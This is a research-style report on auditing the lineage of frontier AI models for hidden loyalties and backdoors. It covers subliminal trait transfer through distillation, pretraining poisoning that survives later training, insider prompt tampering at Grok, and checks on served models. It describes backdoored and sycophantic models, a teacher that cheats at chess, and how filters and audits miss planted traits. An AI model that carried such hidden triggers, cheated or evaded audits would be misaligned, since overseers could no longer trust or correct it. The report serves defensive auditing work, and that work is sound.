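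Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether teacher and student need to share the same starting point. They trained students on number sequences and counted the runs in which a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any untreated control did. Most of the models had 160 million parameters.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
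|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared start, but it is much more frequent and much stronger with one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. After training, the student named the tiger 2.6 per cent of the time, down from 8.4 per cent.

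Tang and colleagues also found transfer under on-policy distillation, where it was more consistent and needed less training than with number sequences. A few hundred distinct text samples, each used several times, produced about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 samples did.

A secret loyalty is much more complicated than a fondness for cats, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports passing more complicated traits from teacher models to students. The teachers and students came from the same Qwen base models.

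- **Counting letters.** A teacher trained on this task answered unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved its own counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.
- **A backdoor.** The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers did so 23.5 per cent of the time, and never when the name was a man's.
- **Cheating at chess.** After training on numbers from a cheating teacher, students tried to hack the game in 58.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.
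- **An arbitrary function.** The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, explaining 92 per cent of the variation. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens explained 38 per cent. A student trained on the teacher's written text explained none.

The random-network result matters most for current practice. The probabilities carried something that the text did not, and DeepSeek and Upstage train on the full set of probabilities. Like a narrow loyalty, the French backdoor is a behaviour that depends on a condition. Nobody has yet shown that a broad loyalty, in which the model chooses when and how to act, passes from teacher to student in this way.

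Backdoors can also spread more directly if some of the distillation prompts contain the trigger. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports that a backdoored teacher can pass harmful behaviour to a clean student, and *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that this happens more easily with on-policy distillation than with conventional distillation.

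### Why filtering doesn't settle the matter

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained students on short answers to ordinary questions instead of number sequences. They instructed the teacher to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and removed every answer in which filters detected a trace of it. Students from other model families still acquired the preference. The table gives the share of "name your favourite" questions that each student answered with the target after training on answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B. Students trained on clean data scored zero.

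| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Draganov and colleagues then tried eleven defences that work on the data, including a fully informed judge model and a model that rewrote every answer. None reliably stopped the transfer.

That result looks inconsistent with the work on numbers, where shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes. The two results probably have different causes. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work which found that the filtered answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, and that people and judge models could often identify the preference by reading them. Transfer between families may therefore come from ordinary meaning that the filters missed, while the signal in the numbers depends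 mostly on a shared base model, and an auditor has to allow for both.

Diluting poisoned samples with clean ones offers some protection. Draganov and colleagues found that the proportion of poisoned samples mattered more than their number, with 2,000 among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. One tampered teacher among eleven might therefore have a weak effect overall. But if the tampered teacher is the one that receives all the coding prompts, it supplies the entire training signal for coding.

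On-policy distillation leaves an auditor even less to inspect, because the student generates the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities. Tang and colleagues removed every single-token spelling of ten animal names (43 tokens) from the calculation. Transfer fell sharply but did not disappear, and an auditor could use this defence only if they knew which trait to look for.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces STIFLE, a method that can identify and block a trait without knowing it in advance. The tests used a single model with 7 billion parameters. The method also assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, which would not be true of a loyalty designed to stay hidden. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues look for the trait in the student's weights after training. Their "weight lens" identified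 it in nearly every student. This makes the method promising for auditors, although the traits tested were simple preferences.

### What to declare about a teacher

Inspecting the distillation data cannot rule out that the student inherited problems from its teacher, so every teacher has to count as an ancestor. This applies even if no customer ever uses the teacher, and even though the European Commission excludes the teacher's training from the compute count.

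Specialists that branched from the student's own base deserve the closest attention, because hidden traits pass most easily between models with a shared starting point. Developers also have the most reason to choose these specialists as teachers, because the shared start keeps distillation stable. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this in *MOPD* when developing the method behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. They started the student and all its teachers from one checkpoint and scored the results on a scale where 0 is the untrained student and 1 is the level of the specialists. The student scored 0.937. When they replaced the maths specialist with a larger and stronger outside model, the score fell to 0.600. With a version of the loss that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score was −1.19.

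For the example model, an auditor with limited time should therefore begin with the ten specialists. The larger teacher still belongs on the list, because Draganov and colleagues' results show that a teacher from another model family can pass on a preference too.

Clean weights are not enough to clear a teacher either. In the original subliminal-learning design, the teacher can have exactly the same weights as the student and differ only in its instructions. Dubiński and colleagues made their chess teacher cheat by adding a fixed vector to its internal calculations, again without retraining it. An insider could do something similar with a specialist that had passed every audit. For each teacher, the developer should record:

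- the fingerprint of the checkpoint, and the run that produced it
- the instructions it ran with, and any other change to how it ran
- the prompts it handled, or its weight *w* if several teachers scored the same answers
- the form of the signal, whether text, scores for single tokens, or probabilities for part or all of the vocabulary
- a random sample of the student's answers, with fingerprints of the probabilities the teacher returned.

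With the last item, the auditor can run the declared teacher on the sampled answers and check whether it produces the same probabilities. An exact comparison is realistic because DeepSeek has already built software that gives bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use. Running a trillion-parameter teacher over ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (two operations per parameter per token), roughly 1/300,000 of the compute assumed for the example's distillation run. A match confirms which model and instructions produced the signal, but whether the teacher is trustworthy depends on its own lineage.

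### Secret teachers, and teachers with teachers

Developers will object that declaring teacher models reveals ones they want to keep secret. This objection is weaker for specialist teachers, since Upstage published the number and subjects of its own. It is much stronger for a large unreleased teacher, which may be the company's next product.

The other difficulty is that a teacher may itself descend from models distilled from earlier teachers. Ma and colleagues trained new specialists in maths and instruction following from their distilled student, then distilled those into a second student, which raised the score from 0.937 to 0.986. A developer could repeat this many times. The list stays manageable as long as each generation of specialists shares one parent. With ten specialists and one student per round, five rounds add 55 runs. If every teacher had ten separate teachers of its own, three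 generations would add 1,110.

The best way to handle the growing list is to attest each teacher once and have later declarations trace back only as far as that teacher. The attestation can cover only the teacher's weights and history, so the auditor of each new student would still have to check the instructions, the prompts and the sampled probabilities.

The auditor can examine teachers in confidence, like the rest of the lineage, which answers the objection about secrecy. This doesn't shorten the list, and outsiders have to trust the auditor's judgement about models they may never hear of. If each teacher is also attested only once, fewer people need to see a secret model, and less often, so the two practices should normally be used together.

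If a teacher's records are missing or suspicious, the fallback is to train a replacement and repeat the distillation. On the sizes assumed earlier, replacing one specialist would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP and repeating the final distillation 6 × 10²⁴, which is feasible at about 3.5 per cent of pretraining compute in total. Replacing the larger teacher would take more compute than the example model's pretraining run, and substituting a vetted model from elsewhere risks the kind of collapse Ma and colleagues saw. A new specialist should therefore start from the same checkpoint as the student. If that checkpoint was tampered with, though, retraining won't remove the tampering, because the student and the new specialist will both inherit it.

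## Continued pretraining and reused base models

Developers often build several releases on one base model, because pretraining takes far more compute than anything that follows. If someone tampered with the base model, all of those releases start from the tampered weights.

### One base, many releases

Nine released models descend from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base. Ettinger and colleagues describe a Think model that writes out its reasoning, an Instruct model that gives short answers, and a set of research models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. Three more descend from the 32-billion-parameter base.

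Each release in DeepSeek's V3 series builds on an earlier one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) started from the base checkpoint of its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek added a component that picks out the earlier tokens that matter most for the next prediction, and first trained that component alone on 2.1 billion tokens. It then trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens and repeated post-training. The original V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), so this *continued pretraining* added about 6.4 per cent. The data had the same distribution as in an earlier stage, so the main purpose was to change the architecture. Developers also use continued pretraining to add recent data or to specialise a model.

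The base model may also come from another company. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor made a coding model from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 by continuing its pretraining on mostly code and then applying reinforcement learning. Cursor trained some extra layers on a checkpoint from midway through the continued pretraining run, so an intermediate checkpoint can also be an ancestor.

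Models can share training data without sharing weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six open models, four of which were trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus. Poisoned data in that corpus could affect all four, although none of them started from another's checkpoint.

### Whether early tampering survives later training

Later training does not reliably remove tampering, so auditors have reason to worry about old base models. The best-known evidence is the "sleeper agents" work of Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, summarise it as showing that a backdoor may still work after further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, doesn't reliably remove it either, and could even make the model better at spotting its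 trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning models after pretraining, which only approximates a poisoned base. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data itself in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Three of the four planted behaviours survived. A trigger could still make the models produce gibberish, in up to 100 per cent of cases, or repeat private text from their instructions. The models also still favoured particular products and false facts without a trigger, and this behaviour is the closest of the four to a loyalty. The fourth, obeying harmful requests, faded. Zhang and colleagues suggest their models may have been too weak to learn it properly.

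Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the test to agents that run commands on a computer in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1 per cent poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often a triggered model still ran the planted command at least once in 32 attempts.

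| Parameters | Most durable backdoor | Same design, different kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training barely weakened the most durable backdoor in the largest model, where the rate was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent at the end. When the poison was written another way, post-training left a rate of only 3.2 per cent with one trigger and zero with the other. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends heavily on the details of the attack, which an auditor won't know. All the planted behaviours were fixed commands, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether more flexible ones would last as well.

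None of these experiments includes mid-training, and Hu and colleagues say its effect is unknown. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the source of the 250-document result. In a separate test, they resumed pretraining an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, Pythia, from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Those 1,700 steps are about 1.2 per cent of Pythia's full pretraining, so a refresh as long as DeepSeek's might weaken the backdoor further, though nobody has shown that it would remove it completely.

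Broad tendencies are less predictable than backdoors. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. About 1 per cent of the training data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They then measured how often each model chose the worse of two actions.

- The good examples lasted. After identical fine-tuning and preference tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model without them.
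- The bad examples faded. They raised the base model's rate from 45 to 51 per cent, but after post-training this model did better than the one that had never seen them. Some versions that met the bad examples only late in training did stay worse.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that further training on chemistry material weakened the values of every model tested, but that models that had learned those values from the start of pretraining still showed them more strongly than the other models.

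Behaviour planted by fine-tuning seems easier to overwrite. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that new fine-tuning quickly erases earlier fine-tuning but has much less effect on what a model learned in pretraining. But new fine-tuning does not erase such behaviour reliably. Huang and colleagues put backdoors into Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning, then fine-tuned it again to install a new, harmless backdoor. Over 115 experiments, the second round erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. The others survived in full or in part, or their triggers now set off the new behaviour. When the model began with two to four backdoors, the second round erased only about 36 per cent. Training the model to ignore the harmless backdoor then removed most of the survivors, but traces of the original triggers remained in the model's internal calculations.

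An auditor therefore can't discount a base model just because a lot of training followed it. Every later declaration has to list the base model as an ancestor, however old it is.

### When a change needs a new declaration

A developer who changes an attested model can extend the existing declaration or write a new one. An extension adds the new run, its inputs and the fingerprint of the resulting weights, and the auditor checks only those. A new declaration covers the whole lineage. The auditor then reaches a new conclusion about the model, but can rely on earlier attestations of its ancestors.

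Suppose the example developer makes 27 changes in the year after release. The table shows which would require a new declaration under three possible triggers. The compute trigger is 5 per cent of the original pretraining, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

| Change | Tokens | Any weight change | 5 per cent of compute | New branch offered to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small fixes | 10 million each | Yes | No | No |
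| 4 rounds of new post-training | 50 billion each | Yes | No | No |
| Continued pretraining on recent data, replacing the old model | 2 trillion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coding model for customers | 300 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research assistant for staff only | 100 billion | Yes | No | No |
| New declarations | | 27 | 1 | 1 |

The first trigger misses nothing, but most of the 27 declarations would repeat the same lineage, leaving the auditor less time for the parts that had changed.

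A threshold based on share of compute misses changes that use little compute but have a large effect. None of the 27 would reach the one-third share that the European Commission applies to other companies' modifications. Tice and colleagues also tried adding their good examples only at the end, during continued pretraining. This stage used one billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of the total, and half of them were synthetic. After post-training, the model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, almost as low as the 13.2 per cent for a model that had seen such examples throughout. A developer could also stay below the threshold by splitting a long run into shorter ones.

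The branch trigger matches what customers see, since each new product gets its own declaration. But it misses new weights released under an old name. It also misses the research assistant, which may be writing code or training data for the next model.

These triggers work best in combination. The developer should extend the declaration whenever the weights change, and the old attestation should not cover the new weights until an auditor has checked the extension. This fits the Commission's lifecycle rule, which treats a developer's own later changes as part of the same model. A new branch should get a new declaration even if only staff use it. The compute share can determine when the auditor retests the whole model, provided it counts all training since the last full audit. In the example, the developer would write two new declarations and 25 extensions, and the auditor would repeat the full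 tests once.

The record for a base model should also list every release built from it. If an auditor later found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base was poisoned, they would need to quickly identify all nine of its descendants.

### Base models without records

Some current releases may use base models that their developers trained before they began keeping tamper-proof records. If the example model's base were one of these, the developer could accept it and state the gap in its records, examine it intensively, or replace it.

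| Option | What the auditor could attest | Extra compute in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept with a stated gap | Everything after the base | None | Every descendant has the same gap |
| Examine intensively | Everything after the base, plus test results for the base | Up to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Tests can miss a hidden loyalty |
| Replace | The whole lineage | About 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A new frontier pretraining run |

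A declared process can honestly leave out pretraining as long as the attestation states this gap prominently. Otherwise, a customer who reads that nobody tampered with the declared process could easily assume that it includes pretraining.

For an intensive examination, Banerjee suggests running the entire training dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would take a third of the original pretraining compute, at two operations per parameter per token. However, the method needs a dataset that nobody could have altered, and without records an auditor can't be sure of that. An insider might have deleted the poisoned documents after the run. The auditor could still test the model's behaviour and study its weights, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The backdoored models that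 Hu and colleagues trained scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

Replacement is the only option that closes the gap. It may be affordable for a small model. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think at about 56 days and $2.75 million. For the example model, pretraining alone could cost between $220 million and $1 billion. The developer would also have to repeat the mid-training, retrain the specialists and redo the final distillation, which would add about 12 per cent to the compute. Because of the risk of subliminal learning, the developer would have to discard any training text that the old model or its descendants had written. That could be a serious loss, since *K2-Horizon* reports using about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in pretraining.

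The sensible course for most developers is to accept the gap for now, examine the base model as well as current tools allow, and replace it at the next planned pretraining run. The attestation should say when the model will be replaced, because a temporary exception without a date could last for years.

### Keeping earlier checkpoints

Banerjee notes that developers already save checkpoints throughout training and record the model's prediction error at each one. If someone damages the weights directly, the error jumps, although Banerjee suspects that busy developers may not check. A carefully planted loyalty might not cause a jump, but old checkpoints can help find the loyalty in other ways.

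An auditor can go back to a less capable version of the model. The scheming that Banerjee and Aarne fear requires a capable model, so an earlier checkpoint may already have the loyalty without the ability to hide it. The auditor can also re-examine old weights as detection tools improve. This is worth planning for because they consider today's methods significantly underdeveloped.

A series of checkpoints can also show when a behaviour appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models checkpoint by checkpoint as they learned a narrow task, and found that the models mastered the task before they became misaligned. If the example developer had saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super, it would have 1,200 from pretraining. If the behaviour persists once learned, an auditor could find the first affected checkpoint in about 11 tests by repeatedly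 halving the range, and then search 25 billion tokens of data instead of 30 trillion.

Hu and colleagues' backdoors rarely worked straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format. The backdoors became visible only after fine-tuning, so an auditor should fine-tune a copy of each old checkpoint on trusted data before testing it.

Storage is affordable if the developer chooses which checkpoints to keep. At two bytes per parameter, the example model's trillion weights take up 2 terabytes. Resuming training exactly also requires the optimizer's state. For each weight, this commonly includes a more precise copy and two running averages, at four bytes each, which brings the total to 14 terabytes.

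| Checkpoints kept | Number | Weights only | With optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of each run, except the larger teacher's, plus the merged file | 16 | 32 TB | 224 TB |
| Every trillion tokens of pretraining | 30 | 60 TB | 420 TB |
| Every 25 billion tokens of pretraining | 1,200 | 2,400 TB | 16,800 TB |

These figures increase with the number of parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), so one weights-only checkpoint at the same precision would be 5.6 terabytes.

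Assuming storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping all 1,200 checkpoints without optimizer state would cost about $580,000 a year, well under 1 per cent of the lowest estimate for pretraining. The developer could also keep the optimizer state for the 30 checkpoints at trillion-token intervals, so that an auditor can replay training from any of them. Souly and colleagues could resume Pythia's training midway only because its developers had published the optimizer states along with the code and checkpoints.

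Old checkpoints also need protection. A base model has had no safety training, so a stolen copy could be more dangerous than the released model. An insider could also replace an incriminating checkpoint with a clean one. The training software should record each checkpoint's fingerprint as it saves it, and no one who can change the runs should have access to the archive.

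## Hotfixes and emergency changes

A developer can change a released model in minutes, often without any training. Some hotfixes alter the weights, while others alter only the instructions, settings or software used with them.

| Form of hotfix | What changes | Does it alter the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | The standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | No |
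| Changed filter | A separate program, often a small model, that blocks or redirects requests and answers | No, though the filter may have weights of its own |
| Changed setting | For example, how long the model reasons before it answers | No |
| Small fine-tune | The model's own weights | Yes |
| Adapter | A small add-on, such as a LoRA, that the software combines with the weights as the model runs | The original file stays the same, but the model behaves as if its weights had changed |
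| Rollback | The whole model, which an earlier checkpoint replaces | Yes, but to weights that already exist |

Adapters are easy to overlook because an auditor who fingerprinted only the main weights file would see no change when one was added. Suppose *W* is a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of the model's weights. A rank-16 LoRA adapter makes the model use *W* + *BA* in place of *W*, where *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows. *B* and *A* hold 320,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in *W*, but *W* + *BA* can differ from *W* in every entry.

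A prompt edit can trigger behavior that a model learned in training, even though a strict definition of the declared training process would leave the edit out because it isn't training. Forethought describes an attack in which a model becomes loyal only when a password appears in its input, and an insider slips the password into the system prompt or the company's code after release. The declaration therefore needs an attachment that specifies the *served configuration*, meaning the weights, adapters, prompts, filters and settings that handle users' requests.

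### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, somebody added an instruction to its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. Users noticed because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company then removed the instruction. Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should, but this assessment is too favorable because nothing had stopped the change before it reached users.

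Someone changed Grok's system prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. According to xAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had such access, or why nobody noticed at first.

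The July failure had a different cause. An update to other code added a set of old instructions to what Grok read, and Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler (company account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). xAI said in a technical statement (reposted in *Groks instructies*) that the problem was independent of the underlying language model. Its engineers traced the behaviour to three lines, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI had promised in May to publish its system prompts, but a published prompt doesn't show what other software adds before the model reads it. The record of a served configuration should therefore contain the full instructions that reach the model.

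In April 2025, an update to the weights of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, for instance by validating their doubts or encouraging their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

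The update went through OpenAI's normal launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the formal tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A comparable case in 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a prompt instruction to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

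| Incident | Time in use | Controls the company announced |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Not stated | None reported |
| Grok, May 2025 | A few hours | Published prompts, review before employees change a prompt, round-the-clock monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | More monitoring and extra steps before release |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About five days, including the rollout and rollback | Behaviour problems can block a launch; new tests for sycophancy; an optional early trial for some updates |
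| Claude Code, 2026 | 34 days (reasoning default), 15 days (bug), 4 days (prompt) | Broad tests for every prompt change, tools for auditing prompt changes, gradual release of risky changes |

### Why neither a size threshold nor prior approval works

A threshold based on training compute would miss every prompt edit, because editing a prompt uses no training compute. The length of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. The Claude Code instruction was two sentences long and passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed that the instruction had reduced performance by 3 per cent. Developers can also misjudge which changes are minor. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" after its GPT-4o update, which it had not announced in advance because it expected the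 change to be fairly subtle.

Requiring an outsider to approve every change beforehand would cover small edits, but it could delay urgent repairs. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an outside auditor had needed two working days to approve Sunday night's prompt edit, the unpatched model could have stayed in use until Tuesday evening. The auditor could keep staff on call, but they would have to judge an unfamiliar fix in minutes, under strong pressure to approve it. They would also find it awkward to criticise a fix they had approved.

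### A sequence that allows fast repairs

In the following sequence, the developer can act first and the auditor checks afterwards. The time limits are judgements and could reasonably be somewhat longer or shorter.

1. Two people authorise the change. One writes it and the other checks it, and neither reports to the other.
2. Software records it in the sealed log, with the old and new versions, the time, both names and the fault it is meant to correct. The serving software refuses any change that has no entry.
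3. The fix goes live immediately. The model's public attestation shows that an unreviewed change is in use.
4. The developer declares the change to the auditor within 72 hours. For a change to the weights, the declaration includes the starting checkpoint and all the training data.
5. The auditor reviews the change within 30 days. Otherwise it expires, and the software returns to the last reviewed configuration.

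One person should be able to switch a product off alone, since a complete shutdown can't give the model a new goal. In July, xAI switched off Grok on X while the company looked for the cause of the problem.

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could have made its Sunday night edit just as quickly under this sequence, and the declaration would have been due late on Wednesday. For Monday's rollback, the auditor would only have needed to match the earlier model's fingerprint, provided that model already had an attestation.

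Two-person authorisation mainly guards against a lone insider. It would have given a colleague the chance to stop the February change to Grok. It protects much less against honest mistakes such as the Claude Code bug, which passed several human and automated reviews. It also fails if both people collude. The auditor therefore still needs to see every hotfix, including those that appear to have worked.

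Some temporary fixes hold back a fault that is still in the weights, so letting them expire can bring the fault back. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found out why its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts that the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to restrain the habit. That habit was mostly harmless, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a more serious case. The model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic dealt with this largely by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and left the training fix for future releases. An auditor's delay should not cause that update to expire on day 31. If removing a fix would bring back a serious fault, the developer should keep it in place, and the attestation should lapse until the review is done.

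An insider could also present an ordinary change as an emergency. The second person should confirm that the fault exists, and the developer should have no more than, say, three unreviewed hotfixes in use at once. This limit would also help honest teams, since Anthropic's three overlapping changes were hard to tell apart. Any fine-tuning counts towards the total that triggers a full retest, so a developer can't avoid the retest by splitting a long run into dozens of hotfixes.

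### Approving kinds of change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress wrote this process into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

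For example, a company might sell software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated software still finds an agreed share of the fractures in a fixed test set.

An auditor of frontier models could approve a few kinds of change in the same way. The best candidates are rolling back to a checkpoint with a current attestation and restoring a prompt the auditor has already reviewed. Both bring back something that has passed a check, so the log entry would be enough and the developer could skip steps 4 and 5. The attestation needs to be current because an insider might otherwise bring back an old checkpoint in which researchers had since found a backdoor.

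Adding stricter filters to the list would be a mistake, even though they only stop a model from doing things. The February change to Grok, for example, was a restriction that protected the company's owner from criticism.

Medical devices differ from general-purpose models in other ways too. A manufacturer can measure a fracture detector's errors in its one intended use against known diagnoses, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and no test score can rule out a hidden loyalty. The FDA's plans also cover changes that a manufacturer can foresee, whereas many hotfixes respond to unforeseen problems. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it could hardly have agreed a pass mark for the repair in advance. The FDA's treatment of security patches is a closer parallel in this respect, because the agency generally doesn't require advance review of changes made solely to strengthen a device's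 cybersecurity.

### Checking that users get the declared model

An attestation provides little assurance if somebody can serve a different model under the same name. An insider might replace the approved weights, add an adapter or alter the prompt, perhaps only for selected users.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that selective changes are practical. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), said that Anthropic would make the model less effective at helping people develop frontier AI. Its methods included changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (fixed adjustments to the model's internal calculations) and fine-tuning a small number of weights. Users would see no notice. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

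*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after strong criticism from researchers and said it would make the limits visible. In the company's apps, requests of this kind now go to an older Opus model and the user gets a notice. Anthropic had disclosed the original policy, so this was not tampering, but an insider could use the same methods without disclosing anything.

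A fingerprint of the weights isn't enough to identify what users receive. For example, Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Anthropic offers it only to trusted partners. The declaration should therefore cover the whole served configuration, including any other model that handles some of the requests.

The most direct check happens when the serving software loads the model. The software calculates a fingerprint of each part of the configuration and compares it with a list the auditor has signed. For the trillion-parameter example, reading two terabytes at 10 gigabytes a second takes a little over three minutes, or less if several machines share the work. If the developer has compressed the weights to make the model cheaper to run, their fingerprint will be different, but the auditor can repeat the compression and check that it produces the same file.

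Anyone who controls the loading software can defeat this check by making the software report the expected fingerprint for a different file. Some chips can sign a statement of which software they started, which makes this harder. A second check uses the model's outputs. The serving software records fingerprints of the inputs and outputs in the sealed log, and the developer keeps the originals for a short time. The auditor later picks requests at random and runs them through the declared configuration to see whether the token probabilities match. As with teachers in distillation, this works best if the software gives exactly repeatable results.

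If a fraction *f* of requests went to an undeclared configuration, and replay exposes each one it samples, then

chance that *n* random requests include at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table shows how many requests the auditor needs for a 95 per cent chance. The compute figures assume 1,000 tokens per request and the example model's trillion parameters.

| Share of requests affected | Requests to replay | Compute (FLOP) |
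|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.03 per cent, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5 | About 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 6 × 10²¹ |

Even the last row is only about 1/30,000 of the example's pretraining compute. Privacy is a greater obstacle than compute, because the sample consists of real conversations. The developer could run the comparison on a secured cluster that shows the auditor only the mismatches.

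Random sampling is still inefficient against an insider who targets one customer, such as a government department. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample for each sensitive customer. If all of that department's requests went to an altered model, a single request from its own sample would be enough to expose the change, even if the department made only one in a million of all requests.

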